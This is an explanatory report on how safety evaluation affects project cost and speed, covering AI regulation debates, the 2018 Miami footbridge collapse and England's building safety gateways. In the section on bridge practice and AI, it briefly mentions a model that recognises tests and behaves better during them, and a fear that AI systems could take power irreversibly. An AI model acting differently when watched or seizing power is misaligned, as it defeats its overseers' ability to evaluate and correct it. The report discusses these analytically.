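# Cost and speed effects of safety evaluation in high-stakes technology development

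## What is being counted, and the comparison with bridge building

Companies that build bridges, oil platforms and aircraft, or develop medicines and advanced AI systems, spend money and time finding out how their products can fail. They disagree about how this work affects a project's cost and speed, and so do the governments that regulate them. Some see it as a burden that slows progress, because a product earns nothing and helps nobody while it is being tested. Others see it as part of building the product and say it saves money, because a fault is cheaper to fix during design than after the product fails.

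In 2026 the argument is especially lively over AI. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported in September that major developers backed a call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, to slow down. They worried that frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, were improving faster than their safeguards, the filters, monitoring and access limits that restrain misuse and harmful behaviour. Two days later Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported the opposite worry, that regulation could stifle innovation.

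In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) tried to answer the critics by comparing the cost of testing with the cost of training. A good set of pre-release tests costs around $235,000, or about 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini model. Wilson concluded that testing is too cheap to slow anyone down. The percentage is correct, but it covers only the cost of running the tests. It leaves out the repairs that the tests lead to and the delays to the release, and a company can lose far more from either.

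The comparison with bridges comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had made it by January 2017. In his conference slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) asked whether the field of AI could change how it defines itself, and noted that civil engineers say "I design bridges" without adding "that don't fall down". He gave a fuller version in *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, an interview with Ford for the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*. He said that staying up is part of what the word "bridge" means, and that in the same way AI that people cannot control "is just not good AI".

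Russell's point is about what belongs in the job, so someone could fully agree with it and still find that a particular check on a particular bridge costs more than it saves. Settling that requires adding up the check's costs and savings.

### Three terms

*Safety evaluation* is organised work, done before or during a system's use, to find out how the system can fail and how likely and harmful each failure is. For example, an engineer might evaluate a fairground ride by loading the cars with sandbags, running the ride and then checking the welds for cracks. A cracked weld is a *failure mode*, a specific way the ride can stop working or hurt someone.

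A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The owner of the ride might argue, from the weld inspections and the maintenance log, that it can carry 24 adults on level ground in a moderate wind. (If the owner moves it to the end of a pier, the argument no longer covers it.)

*Certification* is a formal decision by a regulator, or by someone acting for the regulator, that a product meets safety requirements. An inspector certifies the ride by signing the paper that lets it open.

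Finding defects and granting approval can happen separately. An engineer can find a crack that no rule required anyone to look for, and an inspector can approve a bridge based on a weak argument. For AI, it isn't clear who the inspector should be. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new regulation but thought one proposal was practical in principle. It would require companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to develop the next ones. Lorica's concern was who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough.

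### The ledger

The same sum applies to every case, whatever the technology:

net cost = checking cost + remedial cost + (days of delay × value of a day) − (rework avoided + accident losses avoided)

*Checking cost* is the money and staff time spent on the evaluation itself. *Remedial cost* is the money spent changing the system because of what the evaluation found or the rules required. People often treat the two as one, but the distinction matters a good deal in offshore oil. The value of a day lost to delay includes interest on loans, idle equipment, lost sales and whatever benefit users would have had. A day of checking counts as delay only if the check lies on the *critical path*, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. For example, a month of tests on a bridge's bearings delays nothing if the approach roads need another two months anyway. *Rework* is redoing finished work because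 of a newly discovered fault or requirement.

Every entry is a difference from what would have happened without the evaluation (the *counterfactual*). If the developer would have found and fixed a fault anyway, the cost of fixing it is not a cost of the evaluation.

In an invented example, a check costs 10 million and leads to fixes that cost 5 million. It delays the project by 30 days, at a cost of 0.5 million per day. It also cuts the chance of a 500 million accident from 10% to 5%. In the second column of figures, only the length of the delay differs.

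| Millions | 30 days' delay | 10 days' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost | 10 | 10 |
| Remedial cost | 5 | 5 |
| Delay cost | 15 | 5 |
| Accident losses avoided | 25 | 25 |
| Net cost | 5 | −5 |

The two checks find the same faults, but the slow one loses 5 million and the quick one gains 5 million. A 20-day check would break even, and one off the critical path would gain 10 million.

The 25 million is an average, not the amount any single project would save. Out of a hundred such projects, about ten would have the accident without the check, at a total cost of 5,000 million, and about five would have it with the check, at a total cost of 2,500 million. The difference is 25 million per project. The example also assumes that the check saves no rework, which is unfavourable to the check. If it caught a fault early enough to save 6 million of rebuilding, even the 30-day version would have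 a net saving of 1 million.

Each percentage point of accident risk in this example is worth 5 million, the same as ten days of delay. A project manager can count ten days on a calendar. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance of a rare accident to within a percentage point. (Formulas for when to stop testing run into the same trouble, since they need that chance as an input.)

### Why the savings are hard to see

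In the example, a project that goes ahead has a 95% chance of avoiding an accident with the check and a 90% chance without it, so one accident-free project is almost no evidence that the check helped. To tell a 5% accident rate from a 10% one by the usual statistical standard (an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level), a researcher would need roughly 430 projects with the check and 430 without. For nuclear reactors, there is no comparable group of 430 without safety checks. Where records do exist, they understate the benefit of checks, because regulators and developers check the most dangerous projects hardest. Heavily checked projects can therefore have more accidents than lightly checked ones even when the checks work.

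Safety costs are also hard to separate from ordinary costs. When a bridge designer specifies thicker beams than the expected traffic needs, an accountant could book the extra steel as a safety cost or as an ordinary construction cost. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described a phase of ChatGPT's training in which thousands of people ranked possible answers for accuracy, politeness and appropriateness. The training made the product more useful and also reduced the frequency of answers that helped with weapons or suicide. A company can count all of that work as safety spending, whether it wants its safety budget to look large or wants to complain about the burden of safety.

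Cost estimates also depend on which harms they include. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a view of AI safety as a technical branch of safety engineering with a broader one that also covers bias, misinformation, and privacy and economic harms. Few of these harms have a directly billed cost, but an analyst who leaves them out is in effect valuing them at zero.

Damage to a product's reputation is hard to price. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell predicted that one or two incidents of a domestic robot cooking the family cat would stop people buying such robots. He later told Ford that the nuclear industry had killed itself through Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is too strong, since reactors still run in many countries, but an accident at one company also costs its rivals money.

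Whoever pays for a check may not receive all of its benefits. Suppose the developer pays the full cost of the earlier 10-day check, which gains 5 million overall. Suppose too that of the 500 million accident, 200 million would fall on the developer and 300 million on strangers. The developer then spends 20 million to save an expected 10 million, while the strangers spend nothing and save an expected 15 million. A developer looking only at its own accounts would skip a check that is worth doing. The mismatch can also lead to too much delay, because a regulator who orders a long delay isn't harmed by it, while patients waiting for a medicine may be.

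One remedy is to make the developer liable for the strangers' losses. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that David Sacks, the former czar, wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of a system of approvals. The article also reported that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability would work in the example, because a developer liable for all 500 million would expect to save 25 million by running the check, and so would run it. It works less well when a court cannot trace the harm to a particular product, or when the losses are more than the company can pay.

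### Whether bridge practice carries over to AI

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes how an engineer checks a bridge design. The engineer turns the drawing into a finite element model, a computer model that divides the bridge into many small connected shapes that bend and stretch under load. In every simulation, the force on each piece of each steel beam must stay below the listed strength of that type of steel divided by a safety factor, such as 3. The safety factor allows for things the model does not capture, such as how real steel varies around its average strength.

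Nearly everything in this procedure comes from outside the project, including the strength tables, the theory of how beams bend, measurements of traffic and wind, and a long record of bridges that failed. The main objection to Russell's comparison is that AI developers have no equivalent. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who worked at an engineering research firm from 2015 to 2021, makes this objection in detail. Engineers of very reliable devices know what the device should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will meet, and they have a theory that predicts its performance from its parts. They test mainly to compare measurements with those predictions, and they treat a mismatch as a sign that the theory has left something out. An AI developer without such a theory has no basis for predicting from a passed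 test how the model will behave in other situations.

The task is also harder to specify for an AI system than for a bridge. A bridge should stay up and sway no more than a set amount under a given load and wind. The physicist contrasts this with an AI system that founds and runs a company the way Jeff Bezos ran Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for Amazon's cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet.

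A safety factor of 3 makes sense only when the load, such as wind on a bridge, does not respond to the design. People who want to misuse an AI model look for its weak points, and a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Russell gave the Senate a mild example from the board game Go, in which programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style. No number of games against ordinary opponents would have revealed this weakness.

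The usual reply is that early aircraft and reactors also lacked tested theory and failure records. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States did not begin to certify aircraft until after the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In between, crashes gave designers much of their theory and most of their failure records. Some fields have set limits sooner. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, praised the geneticists who in the 1970s strictly limited their own experiments to avoid creating disease organisms by accident. In the same interview, Russell accepted that rules can come too early, using the example of a safety officer forbidding fire a million years ago, but also warned that regulation written after a catastrophe is often poor.

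The reply does show that missing records don't justify skipping checks, though the first checks are likely to be crude. Whether AI can follow aviation's path depends on the size of the early failures. An air crash in 1910 killed a few people, and everyone else could learn from it. The physicist fears that AI systems could take power irreversibly, so that nobody could apply the lessons of the first serious failure. Working up from weaker systems may not help, just as testing a bomb at a tenth of its yield would not show whether the full bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

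The physicist still does not conclude that AI companies can ignore engineering practice, whose methods the essay calls "the bare minimum" for anything that has to work the first time. Colleagues at the firm built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there and had no failure record for that setting, but their theory was good enough to extend their test results to it, and the component worked. Theory seems to be the most important thing that AI developers lack.

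Others think that existing methods can be extended further. The essay quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wanted hundreds of pages of specification covering particular behaviours and acceptable errors. One reader replied that AI companies already write long documents like this for their current models. Another suggested specifying only the outcomes to prevent, as in STAMP, a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for industrial accidents. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center (2026), came to a similar conclusion from a STAMP workshop, that AI is one component of a larger system and people should make the whole system safe. This seems right for an AI model that drafts prescriptions for a pharmacist to approve, and an engineer from another field would know how to begin. The approach helps less as the model takes over the pharmacist's part of the system.

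Russell accepts most of the objection but draws the opposite conclusion. In the Senate testimony, Russell said that nobody yet knows how to write a safety criterion that would rule out only the AI systems that threaten human survival, but held that providers must still show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them, and that if they cannot, "so be it". Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, blamed the difficulty on the technology the companies had chosen, and compared them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and then complains when the regulator asks for proof that the birds will not eat the passengers. Russell's preferred AI would be "safe by construction" and need no testing, a stronger promise than any bridge engineer would make. It would also require rebuilding the product on a different technical basis, which Russell described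 as "some distance away", so nobody can yet estimate the remedial cost or the days of delay.

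## Independent design checks and the 2018 Florida bridge collapse

Bridge engineers routinely check each other's work for mistakes. The designer uses a computer model to compare the force on each part, called the *demand*, with the part's strength, called the *capacity*. American bridge designers adjust each load by its own *load factor* and lower the calculated capacity, rather than relying on a single safety factor.

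In an independent check, a second engineer starts from the drawings, builds a separate model with different software and compares the results with the designer's. An engineer who only went through the designer's arithmetic would tend to inherit the designer's assumptions. The check should also cover each stage of construction, because a half-built bridge rests on different supports from a finished one and so bends differently.

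In Britain, the riskier a road structure is, the more independent its checker must be. A colleague on the same team can check the simplest structures. More complicated ones need a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, and the most complex need a different firm. According to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*, the government introduced design and check certificates in the 1970s, after several bridges around the world failed. Florida also requires an outside firm to check its more unusual bridges, including one that collapsed in 2018.

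### The joint that failed

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto the road below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

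The bridge was a concrete truss, a frame in which sloping members connect the deck to a canopy above it. Most truss bridges are steel and have two parallel frames. This one had a single row of members down the middle, so one failed joint could bring down the whole span. NTSB investigators found no other bridge like it. The university's design criteria had called for a mainly steel structure and warned against relying on members whose failure would be fatal. Ayub (2019) reported in *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University*, written for the federal workplace safety agency, that the selection committee chose the concrete design mainly for its looks.

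The fatal error was at the north end, where the last diagonal met the deck at about 32 degrees. The diagonal pushed outward at its foot, like a ladder leaning at too shallow an angle. The builders had cast it onto deck concrete that had already hardened, so the joint relied on friction and on the steel bars crossing it to keep the diagonal from sliding. With the values chosen by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, the formula in the American bridge code becomes

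capacity = 0.9 × (60A + P)

where A is the area of steel crossing the joint in square inches, 60 is the strength of that steel in thousands of pounds per square inch, and P is the force pressing the two surfaces together in thousands of pounds.

Part of P comes from the bridge's own weight, which helps in this formula by increasing friction. The cautious choice is therefore to assume less weight, but FIGG multiplied it by 1.25, the factor a cautious designer uses when weight counts against a structure, as it usually does. The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends 0.90 here and considers 1.0 the most that anyone could reasonably justify, although the code does not explicitly require the lower factor. FIGG also underestimated the demand on the joint, which was almost twice its figure. The formula's friction value was for a roughened surface, but the builders had not roughened the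 hardened concrete. Five hollow pipes also ran through the concrete around the joint.

### How the check got cheaper

FIGG had not included an outside check in its price because it planned to have another of its own offices do the work. In June 2016 the state transport department told FIGG that it had to use a separate firm. Louis Berger, an engineering consultancy, bid $110,000 for ten weeks' work, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG in an email that "a lesser fee may be associated with less effort/value". A day later it agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

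NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the scope of the contract when the fee was cut. The contract incorporated design rules that called for analysis of the construction stages, but Louis Berger's engineer modelled only the finished bridge, and calculated the forces within its members and not at the joints. The engineer told investigators about suggesting an analysis of the joints, but said FIGG had not agreed to the time or money for it. The engineer also said that the construction stages had never been part of the job. The lower fee may therefore explain why nobody checked the joints, but it is less clear that the original $110,000 would have paid for an analysis of the stages.

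An engineer explaining a fatal omission has an obvious reason to blame the budget. But the email shows that Louis Berger was already linking its fee to the amount of work involved before anything had gone wrong, though a bidder defending a high price might say the same. Ayub heard a similar account of limited money and time, and reported that one engineer had done the whole review alone.

Louis Berger also lacked the state's qualification for complex concrete bridges. The transport department had turned down its application in 2013 but later mistakenly listed the firm as qualified on the department's website. FIGG relied on the listing and did not ask for the official letter.

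Louis Berger's check found too much bending in a member at the other end of the span, and FIGG added hinges to relieve it. But Louis Berger then certified that the plans met all state and federal requirements, and readers of the certificate could not have known that the check had left out the joints and the construction stages.

The checker was also less independent than the rules suggest. Louis Berger used its own software and had no other part in the project, but the designer whose work it was checking chose it, negotiated its fee and set its deadline. (Aviation regulators go further and let manufacturers' own staff do much of the checking.)

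### Whether a fuller check would have caught it

Louis Berger modeled the main span as joined to a second span, with a finished tower between them. When the main span fell, it was standing alone on two piers, which considerably changed the forces near its north end. Ayub concluded that a check of that stage could have exposed the faults and prevented the collapse. The NTSB focused more on the joints and concluded that the collapse "might have been prevented" if the state's manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint.

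A reviewer probably needed both to model the right stage, which would have given the force in the diagonal, and to compare that force with the strength of the joint. A reviewer who did both would probably have caught the error, because FIGG's demand figure was too low by a factor of almost two. The reviewer might have copied the 1.25 factor, since the code did not forbid it, but would have had no reason to reproduce the wrong demand. After the collapse, federal engineers found both mistakes by applying the same code to the same design.

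The fuller check was therefore probably worth paying for, though it might not have worked. The extra $49,000 would have paid for more work by an underqualified firm, and FIGG would still have had to accept the findings. FIGG accepted the comment about the bending, but its response to the cracks a year later makes it less sure that it would have.

### Nineteen days of cracks

The first cracks appeared on 24 February 2018, when workers in the yard beside the road removed the span's temporary supports. On 10 March a transporter carried the 930-ton span to its piers. Workers then released the tension in the steel rods inside the north diagonal, which the design required only during the move, and the cracking became much worse. Ayub recounts that the crew's supervisor texted his manager a photograph with the words "it cracked like hell". Engineers often accept cracks up to 0.4 millimetres wide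 in reinforced concrete. According to NTSB, the bridge's cracks were more than 40 times wider.

The builder, Munilla Construction Management (MCM), sent FIGG photographs of the cracks and asked for an urgent response. FIGG replied more than once that the cracks were not a safety concern. At a meeting on the morning of 15 March, FIGG's lead engineer admitted that the firm could not reproduce the cracks in its calculations and that he did not know their cause. FIGG planned to retighten the rods to return the span to its earlier condition.

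A tightened rod at 32 degrees presses the joint together with about 0.53 of its tension (the sine of the angle) and pushes the diagonal outward with about 0.85 of it (the cosine). Each turn of the jack therefore added 1.6 times as much outward push as clamping force to a joint that was already sliding. The span fell that afternoon, just after the crew had retightened the rods. Six of the eight traffic lanes underneath were open.

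The NTSB concluded that the repair was a design change that needed its own independent review before anyone carried it out. Fixing the joint in 2016 would have meant adding steel to a drawing, but by March 2018 it would have meant closing a road that carried 60,000 vehicles a day and propping up a 930-ton span. The builder, the university, the inspectors and the state transport department all knew about the cracks, but none of them acted on what they knew.

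### The fee, the contract and the settlements

FIU News' *MCM+FIGG selected to design, build 8th Street pedestrian bridge* (2016) put the cost of the bridge and some surrounding street works at $9.3 million. Louis Berger's original bid was about 1.2% of that, and the agreed fee was about 0.7%. Caplin News' *A new path forward* gave a later figure of $14.2 million for the bridge, which makes both percentages smaller.

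The victims and their families received $102.7 million under MCM's court-confirmed bankruptcy plan, according to WLRN's *FIU Bridge Victims Or Their Families Will Get Their Cut* (2019). CBS News' *FIU Bridge Collapse Victims To Share $103 Million Settlement* noted that Louis Berger had not joined that settlement. NBC Miami reported that the company later settled with the family of one of the dead, weeks before a trial. The main settlement was about 2,100 times the $49,000 saved on the check. It reflects what the claimants could recover, not what six lives were worth, but it is a reasonable lower bound on the loss.

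FIGG's three-week saving in time looks even worse. The university had expected to finish the bridge in early 2019, and its replacement should open in April 2027, according to Luzula (2026), in *Awaited FIU pedestrian bridge due for April use*. Meanwhile, students have kept crossing the road at street level, which the bridge was meant to prevent. A hit-and-run driver had killed a student crossing it in 2017, the year before the collapse. The replacement costs $38 million, more than twice as much as the first bridge even after inflation, but part of the difference pays for steel beams, a second tower and a more conventional method of construction, so not all of it is a loss from the collapse.

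The three extra weeks of checking would probably not have delayed the project. Louis Berger was due to finish reviewing the plans for the span by 5 October 2016 but did not certify them until 10 February 2017, and the builders did not cast the deck until October 2017.

### Does a collapse make checks look too good?

Studying a bridge that collapsed makes the check that might have saved it look more worthwhile than checks usually are, because most find nothing fatal and all of them cost money. A fairer test is how often the fuller check would have to prevent a collapse like this one to pay for itself. The table uses an avoided loss of $102.7 million and three values for the cost of a day of delay. The first is zero, which assumes that the three weeks delay nothing. The second, $2,000, is roughly the daily interest on $14.2 million at 5% a year, and the third is $20,000.

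| Value of a day | Extra cost of the fuller check | Collapses it must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $49,000 | 1 in 2,100 bridges |
| $2,000 | $91,000 | 1 in 1,100 bridges |
| $20,000 | $469,000 | 1 in 220 bridges |

If the check caught only half of all fatal errors, those errors would have to be twice as common for it to break even. Even so, the thresholds in the top two rows look easy to meet for a bridge like this one, which had a single line of support and a type of frame that investigators could not find anywhere else. The bottom row is harder to judge because a design with no predecessors has no failure record to use in estimating the chance of a fatal error.

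An extra $49,000 could easily be a waste on a routine footbridge built from standard drawings over a quiet path, where a fatal design error is much less likely and fewer people would be underneath. This is a good reason to match the independence of the check to the risk, as the British do. Florida's rules did the same, and they put the bridge that collapsed in the stricter class, but the check the designer bought to satisfy them was weak.

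Looking only at collapses also creates the opposite bias, against safety checks. Every check in the sample failed, so anyone who studied only Minneapolis and Miami would conclude that hiring an engineer to look for faults does not work. In Minneapolis, the engineering firm URS had been evaluating the Interstate 35W bridge before it fell in 2007 and killed 13 people. MPR News' *Engineering firm to pay $52.4M in bridge collapse* (2010) reported that URS's settlement brought victims' total compensation from contractors and the state to more than $95 million.

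Successful interventions get much less attention than collapses. Florida's transport department gave the NTSB three examples. In 2004, engineers in Clearwater ordered emergency bracing and counterweights for an unfinished bridge with a badly cracked pier. In 2015, engineers in St. Petersburg abandoned a repair when the jacking began to break up the concrete, and set the bridge back on its old bearings. In April 2018, a month after the Miami collapse, an inspector in Orlando had a contractor prop up a cracked pier. Nobody knows how many of the three structures would otherwise have fallen, so the missing failure rate can't be calculated from these examples. They do show engineers accepting delay and the expense of props because of a crack, which nobody did in Miami.

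## Building safety approvals for tall buildings in England

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that builders had added during a refurbishment. Developers of English tower blocks could choose their own inspectors at the time, just as the designer of the Miami footbridge chose the firm that checked its work. According to Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator*, the fire exposed misleading marketing of construction products, poor enforcement and conflicts of interest in inspections.

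Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022 and set up the Building Safety Regulator, which took over approvals for *higher-risk buildings* in October 2023. Building Safety Regulator (2025) defines these as buildings at least seven storeys or 18 metres high that either contain two or more homes or are hospitals or care homes.

A new tall building in England must pass three approval points, called *gateways*. Gateway 1 is part of the planning application, where the regulator comments on the fire strategy. At gateway 2, the regulator must approve the design before construction starts. At gateway 3, it must approve the finished building before anyone moves in. By law, the regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building at gateway 2, and eight weeks for work on an existing one (BCIS, *Delayed decisions on higher-risk building applications quadrupled in 1Q2025*, 2025).

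### One application through gateway 2

A developer applying to build a block of flats sends in the design, a fire strategy, a declaration that the team is competent and a plan for controlling changes during construction. The developer must also explain how it will report serious safety incidents and keep the *golden thread*, a record of the building's design and later changes.

The regulator first checks that nothing is missing, and returns an incomplete application as invalid without judging the design. Two of its senior officials, Philip White and Chris Griffin-McTiernan, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2025 that about 40% of applications failed this check (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). One applicant had simply asserted that the building complied with the regulations and that the regulator needed to know nothing more.

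An application that passes goes to a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer, with a member of the regulator's staff in charge. At first, most of these specialists worked for councils, fire services or private firms and had other duties. Setting up a team took six weeks. The initial assessment needed about 40 hours' work, but the team sometimes took more than eight weeks to return it. A developer could therefore wait 14 weeks, already past the legal limit, before anyone asked a question about the design.

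Nearly every application led to questions, often in several rounds. White thought the applicant might need two or three weeks to answer, and the team another two or three to assess the answer. Three rounds would bring the total to between 26 and 32 weeks.

The regulator can then approve the design, reject it, or approve it *with requirements*, which lets construction start while the developer settles certain details. It charges the applicant for every hour of review, so each round of questions adds to the fee as well as the delay.

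### Waits from 2023 to 2026

The regulator missed its time limits from the beginning. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2025) indicates that the regulator approved 31 refurbishment applications from the last quarter of 2023, only three of them within eight weeks. BCIS, which supplies cost data to the construction industry, put the median wait for all approved work at 13.7 weeks in early 2024 and 25.1 weeks a year later.

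New buildings took longer. The table's early 2025 figure is an average from FIS (2025), a trade body for interiors contractors, and the August 2025 figure is from Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The 2026 rows use medians from the Building Safety Regulator's bulletins: Building Safety Regulator (2026) for January to March, Building Safety Regulator (2026) for April to June, and *Building control approval application data* (2026) for the autumn. Most external repairs replace dangerous cladding.

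| Period | New buildings, weeks to approval | New buildings, share approved | External repairs, weeks to approval | External repairs, share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 12 | – | 8 | – |
| January–March 2025 | 36 | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | 43 | – | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | 22 | 61% | 36 | 61% |
| April–June 2026 | 22 | 89% | 35 | 85% |
| August–October 2026 | 20 | 95% | 32 | 93% |

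Approval for new buildings now takes less than half as long as it did in August 2025, but still eight weeks longer than the limit. Part of the fall is because the regulator now reports its hardest cases separately. In spring 2026, their median approval time was 32 weeks.

For repairs, by contrast, the median overstates how long newer applications take, because the regulator is still clearing old ones. The regulator says that repair applications submitted in 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks. That range is probably too low, since the slowest applications from 2026 are unfinished and not yet counted.

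The approval rates in the table leave out invalid and withdrawn applications. The regulator counted these as failures in its *Building Control Approval application data* (2025), which reported that it had approved 31% of applications in its first 18 months. On the same basis, the rate for all kinds of work was still 31% in January to March 2026 and about 40% in April to June. The rate for new buildings rose from 23% in the first 18 months to 61% in April to June 2026, but refurbishments inside existing blocks held the overall rate down. In those three months the regulator decided 237 refurbishment applications, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn.

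### Why applications got stuck

The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on the causes of delay. It lists the obstacles to 91 older applications for new buildings. Twenty-five had none, and the other 66 had 74 between them. Building inspectors accounted for 27 of these obstacles, fire and structural specialists (including the fire service) for 34, applicants for 11, and the regulator's own staff for two.

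Specialist reviewers accounted for more than four-fifths of the obstacles. The list probably understates the time lost to poor applications, because the regulator had already turned away the incomplete ones and rejected many others. Some applications stuck with an inspector may also have been difficult to assess.

Qualified inspectors were in short supply. In October 2025, Andy Roe, the regulator's new chair, told the committee that the country had about 650 inspectors qualified for this work and that 200 of them were in management (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). In early 2024 the regulator also inherited 50 projects, some already built, from two inspection organisations that had stopped providing the service, and it received none of their records.

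Charging applicants by the hour could not quickly fix the shortage of inspectors. Fees can pay for more drug reviewers, but the building safety regulator had to recruit from a few hundred people who already had jobs. Hiring inspectors for new buildings worsened the shortage for cladding repairs, as the regulator acknowledged in its October data.

The effect of unclear standards is harder to measure. The building regulations set outcomes and let designers choose how to reach them, and Roe remarked that two good structural engineers would reach the same outcome in different ways. The regulator also kept its specialists from talking to applicants at first, because the Grenfell inquiry had criticised inspectors for acting like consultants to the builders they inspected. White regretted that the regulator and the industry had not worked out detailed guidance in advance. However, better guidance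 on fire engineering would not have helped applicants who left out documents that the law lists by name.

Some of the designs were dangerous. The regulator analysed a selection of applications that had passed the first check but failed the full assessment. It found that 45% of those for new buildings and 50% of those for existing buildings proposed work that would break the building regulations. Griffin-McTiernan told the Lords about several applicants whose own computer models showed the smoke extraction system pumping smoke into the fire exits. Others had not shown that the building would stand up, and a few had left smoke detectors out of the flats.

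The inherited projects give a rough idea of what gets built without gateway 2. Roe said that half of the 34 still in the system were unsafe. The regulator's figures from the same month suggest fewer. It had asked ministers to let it return 27 buildings to the old system and planned to keep the rest, apparently seven, or about one in five, because life-threatening defects prevented anyone from moving in. The inherited projects may be worse than average, since their original inspectors had dropped out partway. A defective building can also stand for decades without a fire, so the number of serious defects caught can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

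### The cost to developers and residents

BCIS's panel of cost consultants reported that the delays were pushing back project starts. For example, a hypothetical developer who has borrowed £10 million at 8% for land and design pays about £2,200 a day in interest. Approval at the 43-week median, 31 weeks past the legal limit, would add about £475,000 in interest.

It is harder to say how many homes the regulator delayed. In October 2025 it was considering applications for 33,670 new homes, but developers would not have started all of them immediately. By November 2026, developers were building 24,689 homes that had passed gateway 2 and had yet to start another 24,833 that had also passed. Even if developers had started none of the homes approved in the previous 12 weeks, about 15,000 of the unstarted homes had been approved before then. Gateway 2 was no longer holding up those homes, though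 the earlier wait for approval may have disrupted their financing.

Speakers in Parliament have cited whichever figures suit their case. In Westminster Brief's *Building Safety Regulator*, the opposition spokesman Gareth Bacon cited London housebuilding at its lowest level since 2009 in criticising the reforms, and the minister Samantha Dixon replied that the regulator had approved 11,962 new homes in 12 weeks. The regulator said in its defence that it could have met its deadlines by rejecting every application that contained a fault. Griffin-McTiernan said that the statistics would then look good but "nothing would get built".

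The delays were more serious for residents of blocks with dangerous cladding, because the repairs also need approval. According to Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025), the Lords committee welcomed the extra scrutiny in its December 2025 report but found that delays were leaving people in unsafe buildings and raising costs for leaseholders, who own their flats on long leases. Charlie Pugsley, the regulator's chief executive, gave the example of a block so dangerous that wardens patrol it around the clock, where even a shared fire alarm needed gateway 2 approval.

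Delaying these repairs reduces safety as well as adding cost. A slow check leaves people living with the old cladding for longer, but it may stop a contractor from installing something just as dangerous. Suppose a bad replacement would stay up for 30 years. A 32-week check prolongs the old danger by 0.62 years in every building, so to offset that on safety alone, it must prevent a bad replacement in about one in 50 buildings (0.62 ÷ 30, or 2%). The annual chance of a fire doesn't affect this figure because it is the same for the old cladding and the bad replacement. If someone would have noticed the bad replacement after five years anyway, the check must prevent one in about one in eight buildings.

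Many breaches of the regulations are less serious than that. But half of the rejected designs for existing buildings were in breach, so the slow check probably still made residents safer overall if bad replacements tend to go unnoticed for decades. An eight-week check that found the same faults would break even at about one in 200 over the same 30 years. Most of the difference comes from time when nobody was reading the application.

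Roe, a former fire officer who was at Grenfell on the night of the fire, told the Lords that making the Act work was a way to honour the survivors and bereaved families, though this is an official's view of what the families are owed and not the families' own. He added that not having a house doesn't make anyone safer either.

### Whether faster review became weaker

The government announced new leadership for the regulator in June 2025. It later moved the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, to a new body set up in January 2026, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). From August 2025 the regulator sent new-building applications to an in-house Innovation Unit, whose inspectors and engineers it could direct itself. From September it also sent bundles of applications to engineering firms. It began to let reviewers talk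 to applicants, and planned to let developers start on foundations before it had approved the whole design. The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025) reported that the Lords committee wanted the regulator to stop handling smaller works.

In October 2025 the regulator announced that the Innovation Unit was meeting the 12-week limit, but the unit had made only six final decisions by then. Those early results looked better than they were because the first decisions from any new system come from its quickest cases. By March 2026 the unit's median time for approvals was 22 weeks.

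The backlog of live applications of all kinds grew from 1,505 in late June 2026 to 1,687 at the start of November, mostly because of refurbishments inside existing blocks. By the usual queue formula, a longer queue means longer waits unless the regulator also decides cases faster. Its pace rose slightly, from 378 decisions in one 12-week period to 403 in the next.

The best sign that speed did not weaken the review is the rejection rate for applications assessed by engineering firms. The firms typically returned an assessment within four weeks, and by March 2026 the regulator had rejected 70% of the external repairs it decided using these assessments. But there were only 30 such decisions, and rejections tend to come sooner than approvals. The regulator also had more reviewers, with about 335 people working on applications in the last full week of June 2026, up from 296 in early April.

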